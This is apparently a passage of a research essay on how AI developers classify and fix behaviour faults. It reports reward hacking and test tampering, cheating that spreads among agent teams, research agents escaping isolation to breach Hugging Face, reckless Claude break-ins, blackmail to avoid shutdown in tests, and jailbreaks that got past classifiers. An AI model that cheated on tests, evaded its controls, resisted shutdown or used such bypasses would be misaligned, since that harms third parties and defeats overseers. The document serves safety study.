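The same flattery would also have been less dangerous a year earlier, when, according to OpenAI, people used ChatGPT less for deeply personal advice. A harmless quirk can become dangerous when people begin to rely on a model for something new, just as an old jailbreak can become more dangerous on a stronger model.

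OpenAI promised to change its safety review so that it would "formally consider behavior issues" such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality "as blocking concerns". It committed to blocking launches based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. This is a real change, because in April the company had let good trial results outweigh testers' impressions. But it didn't define how bad a behaviour has to be to block a launch, or set a deadline for fixing a model already in use.

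Willison (2025) still called the fault "an AI personality bug" while praising the second account for resembling a good report on a service outage. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* later treated the episode as a possible matter for oversight, after a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

### Reward hacking as a coding fault

Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In February 2025 Anthropic described an example in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the heading "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". When the model repeatedly failed to write a program that passed its tests, it sometimes wrote code that simply returned the expected answers, or changed the tests.

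User testing had missed the behaviour because it was rare. Anthropic's automated classifiers found it in training transcripts during safety monitoring. Anthropic reduced it before launch and advised customers who still had trouble to use the system prompt to ask for general solutions, and to watch for unexpected changes to test files. The advice was reasonable for a fault that seemed only to leave programmers with some broken code.

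Prompts turned out to be an unreliable remedy. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces results that METR published in June 2025. METR saw cheating in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR's tasks differed from Anthropic's, so both findings could be correct.

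Unlike the sudo bug, reward hacking had worried specialists long before it appeared in a product. Its standard definition comes partly from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its next two models listed reward hacking among the specific risks it had evaluated. It was still unclear whether a model that learned to cheat on programming tests would behave worse elsewhere.

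In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence that a behaviour fault can lead to safety faults. The company studied a model that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens high-scoring behaviour, and tested it for misconduct that the training had not directly rewarded. Rogero reports that learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer that checked only casual chats would have thought the repair had worked.

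Anthropic had more success with another remedy, telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that cheating counted as following instructions. The researchers recommended this only as one defence among several, and later work has found gaps in it. The experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misconduct, but not how often this happens in released models, whose developers try to catch cheating during training.

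Organisations still classified the same behaviour differently. In late November 2025, NIST treated models' cheating on evaluations mainly as a measurement problem, because a cheating model's score doesn't reflect its ability. It called models' willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions a separate and important issue. If a team only closes the loophole in its test, the model may still be just as likely to look for another.

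Anthropic ran its November experiment nine months after it first described the fault. Anthropic worked on the fault during that time, so the problem was late understanding more than a deferred fix.

### Cheating in teams of agents

A fault's severity can also depend on whether the model works alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests but allowed them to stop and report the problem.

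When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone with this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

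When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout. A developer that rated the fault by testing single agents would therefore have badly underestimated how often it would appear in a team.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if nobody had yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, while 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. The harm per day can therefore grow while a fix waits, which is a reason to act early that the simple formula for exposure leaves out.

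Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Cheating lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

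The experiments used 20,111 agents in total but were narrow. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and one OpenAI model supplied about four-fifths of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The results show that cheating can spread quickly among some models, but the cheats did no damage.

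By December 2026 at least one tester, the AI security company Gray Swan, had come to class reward hacking as a catastrophic risk. Its public record of safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, puts reward hacking under "loss of control", one of four such risks. The company measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days earlier, in 18.6%.

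These rates depend heavily on the tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. According to Rogero, some models that didn't cheat on Thaman's standard tasks did so on harder versions, and METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one early set of tasks. Rogero also cites the research group Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened checks on their work, and found a severe case in nearly 2% of the sessions.

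### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The closest match to hidden impact comes from OpenAI's research systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, agents in training found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although the company had tried to isolate them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared software service.

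OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests. The people running the response didn't know what the internal team had seen, and the company admits that the wider implications were "not yet understood". By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

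The delay from late May to 20 July was about eight weeks, comparable to the delays for many late-recognised kernel flaws. Rogero, relying on an earlier conference talk, writes that OpenAI did not know about the activity until the crash in early July, which would shorten the delay to about two weeks. The late-May date is probably right, because it comes from OpenAI's later account and makes the company look worse.

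The wrong diagnosis had serious consequences in this case because OpenAI fixed the service that had failed, but the agents remained just as inclined to get around its controls. The company later named reward hacking as a primary driver of the incident, since the agents were looking for answers to their tests. An ordinary fault in the tests may have contributed. Of the 898 tasks in the main evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no known solution. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Unsolvable questions gave persistent agents a reason to keep searching, even though such questions look like a test-quality problem.

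The comparison with deployed models is imperfect because an internal research model with reduced safeguards did most of the damage. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some of Hugging Face's private data.

### A new diagnosis for Claude's break-ins

Anthropic changed its mind about a similar set of incidents. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to operational failures", mainly because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

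After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models were also at fault. They had considerable evidence that their targets were real but interpreted it in ways that let them carry on, and they took reckless risks to finish the task. For example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

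Closing the open connection would have been enough if that had been the only fault, but the new diagnosis was that the model had poor judgement, which also causes problems in other settings. Anthropic therefore added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic thinks such actions are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

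Anthropic had reported milder signs in earlier system cards. Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation, and another Claude model had searched for users' credentials. The company had underestimated how severe the consequences of both kinds of behaviour could be.

### Why the cases give no rate

| Fault | When somebody noticed it | When the developer recognised the danger | What happened in between |
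|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Before 24 April 2025 | By 2 May 2025 | Launch, new system prompt, rollback |
| Reward hacking in Claude | By February 2025 | Between May and November 2025 | Partial fixes in training, advice on prompts, new tests |
| Secret communication among OpenAI's research agents | Late May 2026 | 19 to 21 July 2026 | Repair of the service; tests resumed |
| Recklessness in Claude's cybersecurity tests | By 30 July 2026 | Later in 2026 | Disclosure, wider search for incidents |

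Hidden impact clearly occurs in AI models, but none of these developers is known to have held back a finished fix because it had rated the fault low. They either lacked the right test or misunderstood what they had found, so a deadline for shipping low-rated fixes would have done little to help.

Researchers found in 2026 that models mix up who is speaking to them, which can make misuse easier. The table omits this general weakness, which has no clear starting date.

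Many other faults never endanger anyone, as far as is known. In September 2025 Anthropic described three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse, with no known effect on safety. Early in 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had encouraged a "Nerdy" persona with a reward model that happened to favour answers about mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used such answers to fine-tune new models, which reinforced the tendency.

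The goblin talk and the flattery had similar causes, since in both cases a reward signal favoured behaviour OpenAI didn't want. An engineer who knew only the cause would have had trouble predicting which one would matter for safety. The feedback loop that passed on the goblin talk could presumably have passed on a worse habit.

Comparing the four dangerous faults in the table with these four harmless ones can't show what share of behaviour faults are dangerous, because people publish accounts of faults that are alarming, embarrassing or funny, and a developer probably fixes many others that nobody hears about. Four dangerous faults would be 10% of the total if developers fixed 40 general faults in the same period, but 0.1% if they fixed 4,000.

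Counting model updates instead of faults doesn't help much. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of the five and the only one with a safety fault, the observed rate would be 20%. But a sample of five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%.

Gray Swan's figures have a known denominator, the number of test runs. They measure how often a given model shows a fault that people already consider dangerous, so they can't show how many faults that look ordinary are also dangerous.

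The measured rate of break-ins by Claude depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. After discovering that it had missed some transcripts and a fourth incident, it extended the search to about 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found nothing else as severe. If each run produced one transcript, the rate is one in 23,500 for the first search and one in 69 million for the larger one, counting all seven runs from the four incidents. The first figure is more useful for judging the model, because most of the 481 million transcripts presumably offered no opportunity for a break-in.

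### A register of behaviour faults

To get a real rate, a developer would have to keep a register of every behaviour fault it decides to fix, including the dull ones. Each entry would need:

- the date of the first report, whether it came from a tester, a user or an automated monitor
- the developer's original label, which nobody may overwrite later
- the date of each fix, and whether it changed the system prompt, a classifier or the model's weights
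- the date of any later change of label, and the evidence for it

The rate would then be

share with hidden impact = general faults later recognised as safety faults ÷ all faults first labelled general.

Every fault would need the same follow-up period, perhaps a year. Otherwise, recent faults would look safer only because people had had less time to discover the danger. The register would also have to count behaviours rather than changes to the model. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one update, and its early assessment was that the combination may have caused the flattery.

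Safety specialists could re-examine a random sample of closed general faults, much as Zou and colleagues did with low-risk kernel bugs. This would be quicker than waiting for dangers to emerge, and could find some that waiting would miss. If about 1.4% of the faults were dangerous, which is the rough estimate for kernel fixes, a sample of 300 would contain about four. If specialists using good methods found none, the true share would probably be below 1%. They should repeat the tests on newer models and in teams of agents, since a fault that is rare in one setting can be common in another.

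Outsiders couldn't compile this register from public information. OpenAI conceded that it had explained too little about its changes in the release notes for the April update. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks independent investigators need the ability to run the models involved in a serious incident, complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search training data for similar behaviour. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access of this kind for an initial eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of its incidents.

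Developers have less reason to open their records of ordinary faults, because these faults attract no public pressure and the records might later become evidence in a lawsuit. They could avoid most of this problem by publishing only two totals a year: the number of faults they first labelled general and the number they later relabelled as safety faults. An outside auditor could check a sample of the entries.

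## Experiments on how far a fix reaches

A register of faults would show how often a fix turned out to matter for safety, but not how much each fix repaired. A fix for a reported jailbreak may block only the prompts in the report, or it may correct the underlying weakness and also block attacks that nobody has reported. Outsiders can rarely tell which happened from a public case, but researchers can test how far a fix reaches by controlling which attacks they use to train a safeguard.

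Researchers collect successful attacks, train the safeguard on some of them, and hold back the rest. They then measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, on the held-back attacks. New prompts that use a familiar strategy are the easiest to block. Variants, which alter the strategy in a way the safeguard hasn't seen, are harder. Unrelated attacks are the best stand-in for flaws that nobody has reported. Researchers also have to count refusals of harmless requests, because a safeguard that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

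### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, simulated a developer that learns of a jailbreak after release and has only a few examples of it. For each of six published attack strategies, they prepared a set of familiar attacks and a set of variants. They defended three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a small guard model that screened every prompt.

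A few examples are too few to train on, so the researchers used another language model to generate more. It summarised the strategy behind each observed jailbreak, then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the guard on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

With one real example of each strategy, the fix cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% on average, and that of slightly changed variants by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The fix reached well beyond the reported prompts, but for every 1,000 attempts that would have worked before it, about 64 would still work if they were variants, compared with about 4 if they were familiar attacks.

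A persistent attacker could use that gap. If each variant has a 6.4% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of success within 11 tries. Reaching the same odds with familiar attacks would take more than 170. Developers can suspend accounts that keep triggering the guard, so they have a much better chance of catching an attacker who uses familiar attacks than one who uses variants.

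Peng and colleagues compared five kinds of fix. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the attack, a more sophisticated version of the blocklist that might have stopped the repeated Inception prompts. The rules worked well against familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on variants than the fine-tuned guard did. When the researchers fine-tuned the guard on the original examples alone, about 12% of all test attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they added 1,000 imitations per strategy. A developer that trains on a report without adding imitations therefore gets a much narrower fix from the same information.

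The experiment can't show whether such a fix closes unreported flaws, because the guard had seen an example of each of the six strategies. The attacks were also chosen in advance, whereas real attackers would adapt to the new guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways to exploit it. They also think developers shouldn't rely on rapid response alone where one harmful answer could cause great damage, because a developer has to see a successful attack before responding to it.

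### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's researchers tried to avoid waiting for reports. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution. It allowed high-school chemistry, for example, but not the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers about both permitted and forbidden subjects. The researchers varied this material by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying known types of jailbreak, and added automatically generated attacks and a large pool of harmless text. They trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to check the model's answer as it appears, so the system can cut off a harmful answer partway through.

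They chose this approach partly because narrow fixes had disappointed them. In preliminary experiments, they fine-tuned models to resist attacks that had already succeeded, but the resistance did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. They published no figures, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it concerns the same kind of fix a developer might make after a jailbreak report.

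The main automated test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques left out of the training data. Some were entirely new, and others were designed to get past classifiers. Anthropic reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. This is a harder test than Peng and colleagues' variants, because the classifiers had not seen these techniques. However, every attempt concerned one of ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the classifiers had learned to recognise. The result is good evidence that a classifier can stop an unfamiliar technique, but it doesn't show that the classifier would stop the same technique on a subject missing from its rules.

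Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product. The improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to the computing required, but it had not been through the same human testing. The best evidence that the defence works and the best evidence that it is practical to deploy therefore came from different systems. Anthropic later acknowledged that participants in a bounty programme for the first generation had found one universal jailbreak, presumably in a later round of testing than the paper covers.

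One participant in the original programme seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in the surrounding software. After the classifier flagged an answer, the system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text. A general fix for a mistake like this could close a jailbreak that nobody has reported. But an engineer who noticed only that answers stopped a little late could reasonably have filed it as a minor display fault.

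### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two classes of attack that got past the first classifiers despite better training data. One hid the harmful request from the classifier that read the prompt, and the other hid the harmful answer from the classifier that read the output. Sharma and colleagues had already trained the first classifiers to block disguised answers, but some disguises still worked.

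Both classes arose because neither classifier saw the whole conversation. An answer can look innocent when read without its question. The researchers addressed this cause, instead of particular attacks, by replacing both classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that judges each answer together with its prompt. They didn't need special training data, because the existing prompt classifier worked well in the new role.

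The exchange classifier used a lot of compute, so the next version put a classifier that needed less in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, a probe that reads the model's internal activity does this screening. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Probes and classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch attacks that one alone would miss.

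People then attacked each version with questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
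| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system looks the strongest, but the counts are too small to be sure. At the old design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. This comparison is better evidence that the redesign helped, although the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

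In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-classifier system either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of such a jailbreak for the final system may therefore partly reflect who attacked it. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is some independent support for Anthropic's general approach, but it isn't a test of this system.

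The improvement in cost is clearer than the improvement in strength. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, down from 23.7% for the first generation. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop probably did not come from the new design, because the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

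Attacks that get past a classifier can also be less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A partial fix can therefore reduce exposure by making the surviving attacks less harmful as well as less frequent. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that weakens the model less.

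Later in 2026 Anthropic automated more of the search for such attacks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it set a goal in February to build a method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. By its own assessment, it had met the goal by October, after comparing the method with bounty programmes that had targeted its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. If the method is as good as Anthropic believes, a developer could use something like it to attack each fix the day it is ready, without waiting for outsiders to report variants the fix missed.

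### Training the model itself

A classifier blocks content on subjects its developer has listed, so it helps little when the fault is in how a model makes decisions. Safety training seems to give weaker protection than classifiers against determined attackers. On a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues found that safety training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

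In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in fictional situations where an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests.

The obvious fix was to train the model on similar situations. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to misbehave reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much training data, it fell to about 1% on the original tests.

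But this narrow training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic had used it for two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training. Sonnet and Opus differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it illustrates a danger that Kutasov and colleagues point out, which is that a narrow fix can make a fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

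Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice worked better than training on test-like examples. These conversations look quite different from the tests, where the AI itself has to act. About 3 million tokens of them matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did better on the audits.

Changing the subject was not enough by itself. Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no fix. The quality of the reasoning in the examples seems to have mattered more than how closely they resembled the test.

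Two other experiments are relevant to general fixes. In one, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In the other, they made ordinary safety exercises more varied by adding longer instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model didn't need. Misbehaviour in the fictional situations then fell somewhat faster during training. Anthropic made these changes while looking for a remedy, so they were safety fixes. But a developer could easily make its training data more varied for reasons unrelated to safety and reduce a danger it didn't know about.

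### Conflicting evidence on broad training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes less successful experiments, in which researchers added documents about AI behaviour before the final stages of training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chatting and working as an agent, whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made no substantial difference. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

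These results conflict only about training on documents. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. OpenAI calls its results early and expects other versions of the method might work better. For now, a developer that uses documents to repair a fault has to check the finished model, because an improvement halfway through training may not last.

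Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, makes a more general criticism. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, and wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic had published seven months earlier. There, Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training methods carry over better than others on particular tests, mostly using older and smaller models. Lindsey did not repeat those tests, but described the company's overall experience to explain the team's priorities. Broad training can improve on narrow training and still leave many situations uncovered. Claude behaved recklessly in cybersecurity tests after Anthropic had adopted the broader methods,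 which suggests that they do leave such gaps.

It may also be getting harder to check how far a fix has reached. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A developer that checks a fix by reading what the model writes could therefore miss bad reasoning that the model no longer writes down. This is one reason the team wants to monitor models' internal activity directly.

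Kutasov and colleagues do think it is sensible to train directly against a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak. That is hard to reconcile with Sharma and colleagues' experience that such training didn't reliably carry over, unless the aim is only to stop the reported jailbreak. Stopping it may be enough as an emergency measure, but it would be a mistake to close the report and assume that related jailbreaks have been fixed too.

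### Ranking reports by their common weakness

Suppose a developer has 20 jailbreak reports rated High or Critical, and 15 of them exploit the same weakness. The developer trains the model against the prompts in each report and closes all 20 within a week. Its time-to-fix figures would look excellent, but the weakness would remain, and the next variant would arrive as a new report. The kernel developers who repaired several television drivers but missed others had a similar problem, although they could search the code for the same mistake.

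A flaw can cause more exposure after a quick fix than it did before. In the earlier example, a critical flaw allowed 10 units of harm a day and was fixed in two days, which added 20 units of exposure. If attackers then switch to variants that work 6.4% as often, and nothing else changes, the flaw still allows 0.64 units a day, or about 58 units over the next 90 days. That is almost three times the exposure from before the fix. A developer would do better to measure how often new variants succeed after each fix than to count closed reports.

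Broad fixes, by contrast, can shorten the queue. When a developer retrains a classifier to deal with one serious report, the new version may also block some deferred jailbreaks with low severity ratings. The developer can check by running the prompts from every open report through the new classifier. Some deferred reports would need no further work, and the rest would be a list of what the classifier still misses.

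It is unclear how many reports this would resolve. The constitutional classifiers stopped about 95% of held-out attacks, but reported jailbreaks are harder to stop than average because they have usually already got past the current classifier. A weapons classifier also does nothing about flattery or cheating on programming tests. For cyberattacks, covering a whole class may mean widening the safety margin, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

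A report's severity is also a poor guide to its value as a training example. Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each jailbreak strategy because their software rewrote it for other harmful requests. A jailbreak that produced only a swear word could therefore help a developer block the same strategy in requests about nerve agents. A developer that defers the report because a swear word is harmless goes without that example.

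Adding another example to a classifier's next retraining should take little work, since software writes the imitations, whereas a Linux distributor has to adapt and test each kernel fix separately. So when a classifier can fix the problem, there is little reason to leave low-rated reports out of the next scheduled retraining, provided that the new classifier doesn't block many more harmless requests. Faults in the model's own judgement take more work to fix. Kutasov and colleagues needed many rounds of experiments to find a repair that carries over to other cases. A developer can't do that for every complaint, so it still has to set priorities, and it would be better to rank suspected causes than individual reports.

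## Experiments on what a fix changes elsewhere

A fix that affects more than the reported prompts can block unreported attacks, but it can also change other behaviour unintentionally. A general update can undo an earlier safety fix, a safety fix can make the model worse at ordinary work, and two fixes can interfere with each other. Researchers have produced all of these side effects in experiments, mostly on small models. There is much less evidence from deployed models.

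### Why a change to the weights spreads

A kernel patch edits specific lines of code. It can break other code, but a programmer can search for every part of the kernel that uses the edited code. A repair to a file system won't normally change how the computer plays sound.

Fine-tuning gives the developer no such list. It starts from a set of example prompts, each paired with the answer the developer wants. The training software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the probability of those answers, adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this many times. The goal covers only the examples in the training set, so unless some of them involve weapons, the model will keep refusing requests about weapons only if the new weights happen to preserve that behavior.

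The same weights help to produce nearly every answer, so some side effect is likely. For a small update,

change in another behaviour ≈ sum over all weights of (change in the weight × that behaviour's sensitivity to the weight).

The sum is zero only if the terms cancel out or the weights that moved don't matter to the other behaviour, but a nonzero sum can still be too small to notice. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises one account of when the sum becomes large. In this account, safe models are in a "safe basin", a region of weight settings where their safety training holds. Further training can push a model out of the basin if the best settings for the new task lie outside it.

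This weakens the case for shipping every fix as soon as it is ready. Each round of fine-tuning could damage any of the model's behaviours, so the developer has to retest them all. If each round had a 5% chance of undoing some earlier safeguard, twenty separate rounds would have a 64% chance of undoing at least one. Combining the twenty fixes in one round would need only one full set of tests, but the flaws reported first would stay open longer, and a regression would be harder to trace to its cause. The right choice depends on how common side effects are.

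### Harmless training that weakens refusals

The best-known early evidence is from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the responses. After fine-tuning, the share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Malware and fraud were among the subjects where safety fell most, so a check limited to other subjects could have missed much of the damage.

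Newer small models seem to stay safer after fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful questions. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the last pass, the two largest models were about as safe as before, another had become safer, and only the smallest had become more harmful on average.

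Some of the apparent damage was a measurement error. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter also gave single-letter answers to harmful questions, and the automated judge marked many of these as unsafe. The results also depended on the choice of questions and judge.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also found that training on ordinary harmless data did only modest damage to small open models, but that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can weaken its refusal of harmful ones. Developers get many complaints about needless refusals, and correcting them may be one of the riskier kinds of general fix, even though it seems unrelated to security.

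*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that training a model to reason step by step can increase safety risks more than other harmless fine-tuning does.

Outsiders can't run these experiments on the strongest commercial models. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the largest model customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. A developer updating its own model can also mix in far more safety training than a customer would, so experiments on customer fine-tuning probably overstate the risk of official updates.

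Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Another defence, SafeLoRA, compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training, and uses the difference to correct later updates that stray too far from it. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a separate safety patch that keeps working as the model changes. Its training alternates between fine-tuning that erodes the model's safety and training the patch to restore it.

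*Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off between safety, usefulness and cost in such defences. It is hard to say which defence is best because their inventors tested them with different training settings, harmful questions and judges, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Training a model on one narrow subject can change its behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

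The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate because those questions were not chosen for the answers they produced.

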